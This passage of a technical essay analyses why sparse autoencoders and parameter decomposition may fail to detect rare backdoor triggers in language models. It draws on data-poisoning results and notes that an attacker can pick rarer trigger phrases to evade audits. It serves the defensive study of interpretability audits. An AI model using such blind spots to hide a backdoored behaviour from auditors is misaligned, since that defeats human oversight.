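The researcher chooses β, and training treats α as a constant when it computes gradients. When the KL loss in a batch is unusually high, α is unusually low. Suppose that a batch of two 1,024-token passages, a size Karvonen often used, has an average KL loss of 0.1 nats. If a missed trigger adds 10 nats on one token, α falls by only about 5%. In the extreme case from the previous section, a triggered response adds 5,000 nats, so B outweighs the ordinary mechanism A. The average KL loss in that batch rises to about 2.5 nats and, if the squared error stays the same, α falls to about 1/25 of its usual value. The 5,000 nats then have roughly the influence of 200. The scaling makes training easier to tune, but removes most of the extra weight that KL would give to a rare failure that adds a very large KL loss.

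Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, give even clearer evidence that the KL loss can fall without any change in the dictionary. They froze the SAE and trained the language model around it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to a model's weights. The training minimised the KL divergence from the original model on 15 million tokens. With SAEs from Google's first Gemma Scope release, this closed 30% to 55% of the cross-entropy gap. The dictionary did not change, so a lower KL loss alone is not evidence that an SAE covers more of a model's mechanisms.

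Although average loss fell, Chen and colleagues found that loss rose on 37% of tokens, and that most of the overall gain came from small decreases, of about 0.01 to 1 nats, on many others. Adapting only the layer immediately after the SAE gave 88% of the benefit of adapting all the later layers. Auditors have another reason for caution, because the adapted model is no longer quite the model they are investigating. Chen and colleagues accept that this may rule out their method for some purposes.

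Other evaluations of KL-trained latents gave mixed results. Karvonen used SAEBench, a set of tests of how well latents isolate known concepts, and found that his short fine-tune improved some scores and lowered others. SAEs trained end-to-end from the start did notably worse on several tests than other SAEs with similar cross-entropy. He suspects that consecutive tokens from the same passage made the training batches too uniform, but he also suggests that end-to-end latents might be truer to the model's computation and harder for current tests to score.

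A larger comparison is more favourable to end-to-end SAEs. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, trained several kinds of SAE and transcoder on eight language models, using a billion tokens of web text. The end-to-end SAEs generally preserved the model's output better than methods trained only on reconstruction. Removing their most active latents also changed the output more, which suggests that those latents carried more of the information the model uses. In Gemma-2-2B, steering with end-to-end SAE latents shifted the probability that generated text was positive in tone by 0.193, compared with 0.161 for a standard SAE. The paper's own method, which uses KL at the final layer and trains each earlier layer's latents to predict those of the next, did better still on most measures.

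These results are strong evidence that KL helps with common behaviour. They provide little evidence about triggers, because Kaneko and colleagues measured output preservation on 10,000 tokens of web text, where a mechanism like B would have about one chance in a thousand of appearing. Kaneko and colleagues also caution that the features their method discards may still be relevant to the output.

### When KL raises a mechanism's weight and when it lowers it

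Suppose that missing a mechanism adds *m* to the squared error and *k* to the KL loss each time it fires. Switching from squared error to KL multiplies the weight of mechanism B relative to mechanism A by

```
(k_B / m_B) / (k_A / m_A)
```

The firing rates cancel, so the switch helps a mechanism if its effect on the output, relative to the size of its signal, is larger than that of competing mechanisms. B gained a factor of 500 this way in the earlier example. KL helps most with a trigger detector that has a short activation vector and a decisive effect on the answer. If the detector also fires often enough, the SAE may learn it only because of KL.

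Switching to KL divergence can also reduce the weight a mechanism receives. Suppose a model has learned to behave differently once some condition holds, which happens on one token in ten million. The model represents this intention on 1% of ordinary tokens, but the representation has no effect on the next token until the condition holds. If leaving it out adds 0.02 to the squared error wherever it is present, and 10 nats to the KL loss when the condition holds, the average squared error rises by 0.0002 and the average KL loss by 0.000001 nats.

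Under squared error, this representation has the same weight as A, the ordinary mechanism that fires on 1% of tokens. An SAE with room for A would probably have room for this representation too, and an auditor could find its latent active in everyday text long before the model acted on it. Under KL, the representation contributes one millionth of a nat to the average, 1/200 as much as A. Its latent also incurs a sparsity penalty on 1% of tokens while reducing the KL loss on almost none of them, so removing the latent would usually lower the total loss.

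The example is hypothetical, but Braun and colleagues found a real direction that their SAE trained on KL divergence plus later-layer error reproduced poorly except at the first position of each passage. GPT-2 small's activation vectors vary most along this direction just before layer 10, and it is nearly the same as the direction of the very large activations at the first position. The correlation between the original component and the SAE's reconstruction was 0.996 at the first position but only 0.262 at other positions. The ordinary SAE reproduced the component accurately throughout.

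To test whether losing this component mattered, the researchers replaced it at every position after the first with its value from another input. This changed the model's output by only 0.01 nats on average, less than for any other of the 30 directions of greatest variation. They concluded that the component's exact value was mostly irrelevant to the model. Ignoring it also seems to have made the dictionary cleaner. The ordinary SAE had a cluster of 593 latents that pointed partly away from this direction, while the KL-trained SAE had only two in the same region.

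That is a good tradeoff for describing GPT-2 on web text, and nothing suggests that this direction hides a dangerous behaviour. Applying the same test to a model that might hide one is a problem, because a low average does not rule out a large effect on a few tokens. If the effect appeared only under a condition absent from the sample, the average would be zero.

Keeping some squared error in the loss offers partial protection. The later-layer term in Braun's third kind of SAE should help when later layers still carry the stored information, although its coefficient at layer 10 was only one fiftieth of the one used at layers 2 and 6. Karvonen's equal mixture keeps squared error at the SAE's own layer, so the unused intention would have about half the weight it has under squared error alone, which might be enough to keep its latent. The mixture would also roughly halve B's weight relative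 to KL alone, and even the full weight was 200 times smaller than A's.

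## How a limited dictionary leaves rare features without a latent

The researcher fixes the size of an SAE's dictionary before training, so the SAE can't have a latent for everything. A mechanism that adds almost nothing to the average loss therefore has to compete for a latent with ordinary features that add more. Its tiny weight in the loss would do little harm if the dictionary had room for every feature.

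### Dividing latents among features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath treat SAE training as the problem of dividing *N* latents among the features in a model's activations. If feature *i* has firing rate *pᵢ* and the SAE uses *nᵢ* latents for it, training minimises

```
p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …
with n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + … = N
```

Here, *Lᵢ*(*nᵢ*) is the loss that remains each time feature *i* fires. The feature that carries a trigger mechanism's signal represents that mechanism in the sum.

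In the simplest case, one latent captures a feature completely and a second adds nothing. As before, giving feature *i* its first latent lowers the average loss by *pᵢ*(1 − λ), where *pᵢ* is the fraction of tokens on which the feature fires and λ is the sparsity penalty. The loss is therefore lowest when each of the *N* most frequent features gets one of the *N* latents. Suppose a model has four features that fire on 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.001% of tokens, the SAE has three latents, and λ is 0.1. Leaving out the rarest feature raises the average loss by 0.000009, compared with 0.009 for the next rarest.

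Rare features lack a latent because *N* is limited, not because of the sparsity penalty. As long as λ is below 1, *pᵢ*(1 − λ) is positive for even the rarest feature, so with unlimited latents and unlimited data, the best SAE would have a latent for every feature.

Under KL, features differ in how much each firing adds to the loss when the feature has no latent. Ignoring the penalty, the best dictionary of *N* latents represents the *N* features with the largest *pᵢ* × *dᵢ*. KL therefore changes how features rank, but the dictionary still has room for only the first *N*.

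To see how far KL could move the trigger mechanism B, suppose the *i*-th most frequent feature fires on one token in *i*, so the millionth fires once in a million tokens. This rate of decline is roughly realistic. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) ranked the latents of three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B by firing rate. In the middle of the ranking, the rate fell as a power of the rank, with exponents from −1.00 to −1.20. The fit was approximate (R² was 0.87 to 0.89), and the least active latents fired even less often than the power law predicts. The sample of 100,000 tokens was too small to measure latents nearly as rare as B.

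B fires once in ten million tokens, so under squared error it would rank about ten-millionth. Under KL, it adds one millionth of a nat to the average loss. If every ordinary feature adds 0.02 nats to the loss per firing, as A does, B contributes as much as an ordinary feature that fires once in 20,000 tokens, so it would rank about 20,000th. The dictionary of 46,080 latents that Braun and colleagues used would have room for it.

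This result is much better for KL than the direct comparison with A, but it assumes that B is the only rare feature with a large effect. If 1% of all features also have an effect of 10 nats per firing, about 100,000 of them fire more often than B, so B falls to about 120,000th place and no longer fits in the dictionary. If the share is 10%, B falls to about millionth place. Such features may well be common, because a model that has memorised an obscure name or a line of verse predicts the next few tokens much better than one that has not. KL's value to an auditor depends heavily on how the effect per firing varies among rare features, which is an open empirical question.

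An attacker can also choose a rarer phrase. If the phrase occurred once in a billion tokens, B would rank about two millionth, even if it were the only rare feature with a large effect.

### Common features that use many latents

The ranking assumes that each feature needs just one latent, but some features, called feature manifolds, vary along a curve or surface instead of a single direction. For example, the days of the week lie roughly on a circle in some models' activations.

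Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs to reconstruct points on a circle. Each latent covered one arc, and SAEs with more latents divided the circle into shorter arcs. Adding latents kept lowering the total loss slightly until the circle had dozens of them.

Small gains of this kind can outweigh the gain from representing a rare feature. If a manifold is present on 10% of tokens, an extra latent that reduces its loss per firing by only 0.00001 lowers the average loss by one millionth. A latent for a simple feature that fires once in a million tokens can lower the average loss by at most the same amount. In one simulation, the most frequent feature was a manifold whose loss fell slowly as it gained latents, and every other feature needed only one latent. An SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features, because nearly all the remaining latents went to the manifold.

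In the model, two exponents determine how many more features a larger dictionary finds. Firing rates fall with rank *i* as 1/*i*^(1+α), and a manifold's loss falls with its number of latents *n* as 1/*n*^β. The number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size *N* if β is larger than α, but only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger finds about five times as many features.

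Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, and their best evidence suggests that they don't. They measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, where the feature always has the same strength. But when they let its strength vary too, which they think is more realistic, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension. An SAE that used many latents on one manifold should also have many that point in nearly the same direction, and they found few of these in the Gemma Scope SAEs.

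Their estimate of α seems too high, which strengthens the doubt. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, firing rates fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and they took this to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their definition the slope should be −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative. The slopes that Peter and Søgaard found would put α between 0 and 0.2. A lower α makes it less likely that β is smaller than α. All of these figures are uncertain, because the firing rates of learned latents may not match those of the model's own features.

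Later evidence is less reassuring. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B usually spread a manifold over more latents than it has dimensions. Many of these latents were redundant or responded to overlapping parts of the manifold. In a synthetic test with known manifolds and 512 latents, the SAE represented the manifolds compactly when about four latents were active per token, and less compactly when more were active. They did not measure how many rare features an SAE loses because manifolds use extra latents.

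### Which concepts have a latent

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) provides the most direct evidence that frequency determines what a dictionary contains. The team trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. To check whether a concept had a latent, they gave the model a prompt that named the concept and took the five most active latents on the last token. A language model described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept.

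Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest SAE.

They then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones usually did not. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. The largest SAE had about 12 million alive latents, so the even-odds frequency was a little under one in 12 million. B, at one in ten million, would have slightly better than even odds of having a latent in that SAE if it behaved like an ordinary word.

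Most dictionaries are much smaller. The ordinary SAE that Braun and colleagues examined had 26,000 alive latents, so the same rule would put its threshold near one in 26,000. B is nearly 400 times rarer than that. The rule may not carry over from Claude to GPT-2 small, but the threshold would have to be too high by a factor of nearly 400 to change the conclusion.

These results fit the allocation model well, except that the model predicts a sharp cutoff, while the chance of having a latent rose gradually with frequency. The results are also confounded, because the SAEs trained on data similar to Sonnet's pretraining data, so a concept that was rare for the SAEs was also rare for Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether rarity in the SAEs' data or in Sonnet's mattered more. A planted backdoor separates the two, because its trigger can be common in the model's training data and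 absent from the SAE's.

A dictionary can sometimes retain information about a feature that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent with one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. Research on image models suggests that an SAE may even respond to a concept absent from its training data. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes SAEs trained on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, without any images of tench, a kind of fish. Leaving tench out had little effect on how well the latents captured the ten classes overall, tench included, though an average over ten classes could hide a worse result for tench itself.

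Combinations of other latents do not always represent a rare feature. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an SAE trained on bird photographs had no dedicated latent for purple underparts, which few birds in the collection had. None of the four images that the matching procedure retrieved showed them. A trigger phrase may be even harder to represent through other latents. Latents for "quartz" and "ledger" could show that both words are present, but the signal that changes the answer may have its own direction, which those latents might not reproduce.

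A very large number of features could lack a latent. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah discusses the same SAE, which had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods. Claude had also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections, and Olah guesses that each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such things. That suggests there are at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found, each correspondingly rarer. He writes that without a breakthrough, features below some frequency may be effectively impossible to find. The estimate is informal, but it supports the suspicion that B has many rare competitors.

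### How often the training data contains a rare feature

A larger dictionary can still leave rare features without a latent, because many of its latents may be dead. In Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE, about 2% of latents were dead, meaning they did not activate on any of 10 million tokens. In the largest, 65% were dead, so about 22 million latents were idle while many boroughs had none. A few may have been detectors for features too rare to appear in that sample, since a perfect detector for B would have a 37% chance of staying silent on 10 million tokens. But the allocation model assumes that training finds the best possible division of latents, and here it clearly did not.

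One reason may be that the training data contains too few examples of rare features. Templeton and colleagues point out that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a feature, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. In the 410 million tokens that Braun and colleagues used, B fires about 41 times.

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, studied how many different activation vectors an SAE needs if training can reuse them. They note that a feature with firing rate *p* is absent from a set of *U* independent vectors with probability (1 − *p*)^*U*. Reusing the set cannot add the feature.

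In one study, researchers trained 96 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to 128,000 latents. For each dictionary size, they held the total amount of training fixed and varied how much of it was repetition. Quality rose quickly with the number of unique vectors and then levelled off. With the longest training, the number of unique vectors at which quality levelled off doubled each time the dictionary doubled, from 20–40 million for the smallest to 160–320 million for the largest. Templeton and colleagues had expected this proportional growth.

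Koriagin and colleagues recommend storing the smallest set that reaches the plateau, which reduced storage by a factor of 8 to 64, depending on the dictionary and the length of training. This rule works well for average quality, and it held up in different layers, in other models, and on mathematical text and code. But the expected counts show that it is a bad rule for B.

| Data | Tokens | Expected firings of B | Chance that B never fires |
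|---|---|---|---|
| Koriagin and colleagues, test set | 1 million | 0.1 | 90% |
| Koriagin and colleagues, smallest recommended set | 8 million | 0.8 | 45% |
| Koriagin and colleagues, smallest dictionary with longest training | 20 million | 2 | 14% |
| Braun and colleagues, training set | 410 million | 41 | almost zero |

With 20 million vectors and 64 passes, the SAE would typically train on the same two examples of B 64 times each. The test set would not reveal the problem, because Koriagin and colleagues measured quality mainly by the share of variance the SAE explained on a million new tokens. B would probably not occur in those tokens, and one occurrence would hardly change the average.

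Rarity also slows learning from the examples that do occur. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts an SAE latent's direction only on tokens where the latent is active. If each firing closed 1% of the remaining gap between the latent's current direction and the correct one, 66% of the original gap would remain after B's 41 firings. The 1% is illustrative, and optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each update, may weaken the effect.

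Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, analyse this slowdown and propose a correction that roughly divides each latent's update by its firing rate. They prove that rare and common features then have the same local learning rate. Their synthetic test used a dictionary with one latent for every true feature, so the slowdown does not depend on competition for latents.

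The correction makes better use of the examples in the data but cannot supply missing ones. On Gemma-2-2B, the method matched the Gemma Scope SAEs at detecting known concepts after about 6 million tokens, compared with the 8 billion used to train those SAEs. However, a sample of 6 million tokens has a 55% chance of not containing B.

Even when an SAE learns a rare latent, another training run may produce a different one. In *Position*, which argues that SAEs should give consistent results across runs, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained several SAEs on Pythia-160M with 500 million tokens and different random starting points. They matched latents between runs and measured how closely the directions agreed, where 1 means identical.

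| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

B's rate of 0.1 per million is at the bottom of the rarest group, which contains less than 1% of the latents. A language model that compared written descriptions of matched latents rated their agreement in meaning at about 4 out of 10 when the similarity between their directions was 0.34 to 0.58, and about 8 when it was above 0.58. An auditor therefore could not rely on a second run to confirm a rare latent from the first.

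Song and colleagues also tested competition directly, using synthetic data with 800 true features in ten equal groups and an SAE with only 80 latents. The number of latents matching a group grew in proportion to the group's frequency raised to the power 1.4, so a group twice as common had about 2.6 times as many. The SAE also recovered the common groups' features more accurately. Because the researchers knew the true features and controlled their frequencies, the result is good evidence for the allocation model's main prediction, though only on a small scale.

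### Why extreme sparsity can help recovery

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that SAEs generally fail to recover a model's true features unless those features are extremely sparse, meaning each is almost always zero. On a quick reading, this seems to contradict the claim that a limited dictionary leaves out rare features, because it suggests that rarity makes a feature easier to recover.

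Cui and colleagues base their argument on interference between features. Suppose the model stores two features in opposite directions, and on some token one has strength 1.0 and the other 0.8. The activation vector contains only the difference, 0.2, so the SAE underestimates the first feature at 0.2 and misses the second entirely. This cancellation almost never happens if features are so sparse that two are almost never active together. In that limit, Cui and colleagues prove that the true features minimise the loss, and that the true features are the only solution when the dictionary has exactly as many latents as there are features. In an experiment with 200 features and 200 latents, the average number of true features that activated each latent fell as the features became sparser.

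The theorem assumes that every feature is equally sparse and that the dictionary has at least one latent per feature, so features don't compete for latents. It also uses an exact average over the whole distribution, so no feature is short of examples or missing from the sample. In the allocation model, making every feature a thousand times rarer multiplies every term in the sum by the same factor, so the best division of latents doesn't change, whereas making only B rarer moves it down the ranking.

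The two results are therefore compatible, but the one that favours sparsity does not help B. A feature is protected from cancellation when other features are rarely active at the same time, and dozens of ordinary latents are usually active on a token where a trigger fires, however rare the trigger is.

Cui and colleagues also propose a modified loss that gives more weight to the dimensions of the activation vector where features interfere less. With one setting, it raised an interpretability score for the latents by an average of 3.8 percentage points across the layers of Pythia-160M. The modified loss still counts each token equally, so it does not offset a feature's low firing rate.

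### Why the model learned the mechanism when the SAE did not

Language models also learn by minimising an average loss. If a trigger has too little weight in an SAE's average loss for the SAE to learn it, one might expect that the language model has not learned it either.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, show that a model can learn a trigger from very few examples. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally, but with 100 the attack did not succeed.

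The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, so the trigger appeared about once in a billion tokens, and the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the text. For the smallest models the share was 0.0035%, about twenty times higher, but the attack worked equally well on both. Its success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. The same was true of a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and of backdoors added during fine-tuning.

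This qualifies the argument from averages. A low firing rate reduces the trigger's influence on each training step, but a longer run has more steps, and ordinary text does little to reverse what the model has learned about the trigger because that text doesn't contain it. If a learner has spare capacity, the total number of examples can matter more than their average weight.

SAEs are usually trained on far fewer poisoned documents than the models were. A random sample of 410 million tokens from the largest models' training data would contain 0.4 poisoned documents on average, with a 67% chance of containing none. A sample of 8 billion tokens, as for Gemma Scope, would contain about eight. An SAE learns differently from the models and might need fewer examples, but it cannot learn a feature that never appears in its sample.

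The model can also represent more features than the SAE because superposition lets it store them in overlapping directions, which works best when they are rare. The SAE is meant to undo that overlap, so it needs a separate latent for each feature. A rare feature is easier for the model to store, but a latent for it does less to reduce the SAE's average loss.

An attacker who controls the fine-tuning data can make a trigger common in that data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them, and again the attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples. A trigger in 250 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples appears in one of every forty, but it may never appear in the web text used to train an SAE.

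Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, so a model may lose a mechanism that its later training data never uses. How much the backdoor weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples, and it could still work after more than a thousand additional steps.

The objection is stronger for a dangerous capability that the model learned from ordinary pretraining text. That text must have contained enough examples for the model to learn it, so an SAE with enough latents, trained on a similar amount of the same data, might learn a latent for it too. But Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive latents, roughly 80 times as many as their largest SAE had.

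## Parameter decomposition: worst-case ablations averaged over ordinary inputs

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into pieces that always add up to the original weights, so a rare mechanism cannot drop out of the total, whereas an SAE's copy of an activation vector can lose a signal. The strongest version of the method also trains on KL divergence and checks its pieces against the most damaging ablations it can find, where ablating a piece means shrinking or removing it. Of the KL-trained methods, this one should be the most likely to avoid underweighting rare mechanisms through averaging.

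*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes this version, adversarial parameter decomposition. It builds on two earlier methods that worked mainly on toy models. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used gradients to estimate which components mattered on each input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used random ablations instead. The new method adds adversarial ablations, and Bushnaq's group applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a public text collection.

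### Components, causal importance and masks

The method writes each weight matrix *W* as

```
W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ
```

Each term *uᵢvᵢᵀ* is a rank-one matrix, called a component here (the paper calls it a "subcomponent" and sometimes groups several into one larger unit). Given an input vector *x*, it outputs *uᵢ* multiplied by the dot product of *vᵢ* and *x*. The catch-all component Δ is what remains of *W* after subtracting the others. The researchers split 24 matrices into 38,912 components, plus one Δ per matrix.

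A separate network gives each component a causal importance *gᵢ* between 0 and 1 on every token. A score of 0 means the network predicts that removing the component would leave the model's output unchanged, and a score of 1 means it predicts that the component must be kept. This network has roughly 540 million parameters, based on its published dimensions, and is trained on the same text as the components.

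Training tests the predictions by ablating components. Each component gets a mask *mᵢ*, and a masked matrix *W′* replaces *W*:

```
mᵢ = gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ) rᵢ      with rᵢ anywhere from 0 to 1
W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + m₃u₃v₃ᵀ + … + m_Δ Δ
```

If *gᵢ* is 1, the mask is 1 for any *rᵢ*. If *gᵢ* is 0.3, the mask lies between 0.3 and 1. If *gᵢ* is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. Δ always has an importance of 0, so the model should work without it.

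The masked model should match the original for every choice of *r*, which is stricter than requiring a match only when all the unimportant components are removed at once. If two components have equal and opposite effects on the output, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both have to count as important.

Nobody can try every combination, so training draws some values of *r* at random and finds others by gradient ascent, which adjusts them to make the KL divergence as large as possible. This gives two KL losses:

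```
random loss      = average over inputs x and random r of KL(original, masked)
adversarial loss = maximum over r of the average over inputs x of KL(original, masked)
```

The full training loss is

```
0.5 · adversarial loss + 0.5 · random loss
  + 0.0002 · importance loss + 0.0001 · frequency loss
  + 10⁷ · mean squared entry of Δ
```

The importance and frequency losses reduce the number of components that count as important on each token. The finished decomposition averaged 205 important components per token. Running the model on only those components raised its cross-entropy from 2.71 to 2.94 nats.

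Without an adversary, a search for the components behind a prediction can find a set that reproduces the answer but leaves out most of what the model was doing. For example, after "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search without an adversary found six components that gave "her" a probability of 0.895 on their own, but an adversary that could turn the other components partly back on pushed that probability below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 components, and the probability under attack was then 0.443.

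The method also performed more consistently than the KL-trained transcoders on the three substitution tests described earlier, with cross-entropy rising by 0.32 to 0.42 nats. Some transcoders did better in the setting they were trained for, with a rise as low as 0.18 nats, but in a different setting the rise reached about 3.5 nats. This is good evidence that training against ablations makes a decomposition more faithful on ordinary text, the only kind these tests used.

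### The adversary chooses the ablations, not the inputs

The adversarial loss takes the maximum over *r* and the average over sampled text. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) puts the choice of masks inside the average over inputs. This lets the adversary do more damage, because it can tailor the masks to each input instead of sharing them across many. With either order, an input that makes up a fraction *p* of the sample adds at most *p* times the largest KL divergence that any mask can cause on it. An input that is never in the sample adds nothing to the loss, so it places no constraint on the decomposition.

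The adversary can therefore raise the loss per firing, *d*, but not the firing rate. The trigger mechanism B fires once in ten million tokens, so at 10 nats per firing it adds one millionth of a nat to the average. At about 40 nats, the largest average divergence Bushnaq and colleagues measured under any attack, B would add four millionths. By comparison, the two KL losses together contributed about 0.41 to the total at the end of training.

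The training run used 400,000 batches of 64 passages with 512 tokens each, or about 13 billion tokens. B would fire about 1,300 times in that run, or once every 305 batches, but the adversary would have little chance to exploit those firings. It carries its *r* values over from one batch to the next and adjusts them three times per batch, with a learning rate of 0.01. When the trigger appears, the values are therefore still close to those that did the most damage on ordinary text, and whether they remove B is largely a matter of luck. For a mechanism this rare, the adversarial loss is probably not much better than the random one.

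The researchers limited the adversary by making all the passages in an evaluation batch share the same *r* values, so an attack succeeds only if it exploits a flaw that affects many inputs. Without this limit, the adversary could tailor its masks to a single input and make nearly every component seem important. Suppose 1,000 idle components each add either 0.01 or −0.01 of noise to some output. With random signs, the total noise is about 0.3. The adversary could remove the negative contributions and keep the positive ones, which would raise the total to about 5. The limit is sensible if the goal is to describe or edit the model's usual behaviour. But by design, it gives little weight to flaws that appear on only a few inputs, such as a missing trigger mechanism.

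Finding the worst case over inputs requires a different search. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the sentences on which a circuit diverged most from the full model, and they suggest building this worst-case measure into automatic circuit discovery. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers worst cases over both inputs and ablations. Its verifier certifies that a circuit stays faithful for every input within a small distance of a given one, and for a range of values substituted outside the circuit. That guarantee would not normally cover a trigger, because adding "Quartz ledger:" to a prompt is not a small numerical change.

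### What the minimality losses do to rare components

The importance and frequency losses are easiest to follow when every causal importance is either 0 or 1. The importance loss is then the average number of important components per token. The frequency loss multiplies each component's share of that number by log₂(1 + *s*), where *s* is the number of tokens in the batch on which the component is important. With the coefficients above, a component's penalty per firing is

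```
0.0002 + 0.0001 · log₂(1 + s)
```

The ordinary mechanism A, which fires on 1% of tokens, would fire about 328 times in a batch of 32,768 tokens, with a penalty of about 0.001 per firing. If B fires once in a batch, its penalty is 0.0003. Both penalties are tiny compared with the several nats that an ablation can add if the decomposition wrongly scores B as unimportant. As with an SAE's sparsity penalty, the firing rate multiplies both the penalty and the benefit, so these losses don't favor excluding B, and the frequency loss penalizes B even less than A.

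The frequency loss is meant to separate computations that share a component. Two rank-one matrices that read from the same direction, or write to the same direction, add up to another rank-one matrix. One component can therefore perform both computations, and splitting it would not lower the importance loss. With the frequency loss, splitting it lowers the average loss by about two millionths if the two computations each occur on a different 1% of tokens.

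If A and B share a component, splitting them lowers the loss by about 0.0009 each time B fires. Because B fires so rarely, the average loss falls by only 9 × 10⁻¹¹, less than 1/20,000 of the reduction for the two common jobs. The frequency loss therefore helps rare mechanisms in principle, but the help shrinks with the firing rate, like everything else in the average.

Bushnaq and colleagues' theoretical argument for the logarithm also weights components by how often the model uses them. They ask how precisely a description must specify each component's weights to keep the total KL divergence over a batch below a fixed limit. An error in a component counts each time the model uses it, so a rarely used component needs less precision. If divergence grows with the square of the error, and equal errors in A and B add the same divergence per use, the error in B's weights can be about 316 times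 as large as the error in A's for the same total divergence.

### Counting alive components

The paper counts a component as alive if its mean causal importance is above one in a million, and 9,972 of the 38,912 components passed. A component that detected B perfectly would have a mean importance of one in ten million, a tenth of the threshold, so an auditor who looked only at alive components would never see it.

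The threshold is useful because the importance network often produces very small scores that mean little. The researchers usually see a sharp gap between the components in use and the rest, and they recommend averaging importances over a batch to find it. But a batch of the size they trained on has only a 0.3% chance of containing B.

The roughly 29,000 unused components also mean that a limited dictionary, a serious problem for SAEs, is probably not the main obstacle here. When the researchers varied the number of available components from half to four times that of the main run, the number that activated at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The transcoders they tested used nearly all their latents at every size. The researchers take the flat count as evidence that their method avoids feature splitting, and a comparison of the directions across runs supports them.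 But the flat count does not show that the method has found every mechanism, because a component for B would fall below the threshold at every size.

Some dangerous mechanisms may be much more common than B. A reader commenting on the Alignment Forum announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* guessed that circuits for a deceptive character might be active on about one in 10,000 pretraining tokens rather than one in ten million, and much more often after further training. At one in 10,000, a mechanism would fire 1.3 million times during this training run, and its component's mean importance could be 100 times the alive threshold. No measurements support this guess, but if it is right, parameter decomposition has a good chance of finding such circuits. A deliberately planted trigger could still be as rare as B.

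### Where a rare mechanism's weights can end up

The best reply to the argument from averages is that the components and Δ sum to the original weights by definition. With every mask set to 1, the decomposed model therefore behaves exactly like the original on both the trigger and ordinary text, which an SAE does not guarantee.

The penalty on Δ strengthens this reply, because it depends only on the weights and would be the same if the training text never contained the trigger. The decomposed matrices have about 28 million entries, so the coefficient of 10⁷ adds about 0.35 to the loss for each unit of squared weight left in Δ. If B's weights form a rank-one matrix whose squared entries sum to 1, and that matrix is at right angles to the rest of Δ, leaving it in Δ would add about 0.35. That is about 350,000 times B's contribution of one millionth to the average KL loss, so the incentive to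 move B's weights out of Δ is strong however rarely B fires.

But many different sets of components can add up to the same matrix, and the penalty does not favour any one of them. The main training run began with 400 steps on this penalty alone, before the text had any influence. The other losses then reorganised the components according to what they do on ordinary text. If that text contains no trigger, B's weights can stay spread over several components with little effect on those losses.

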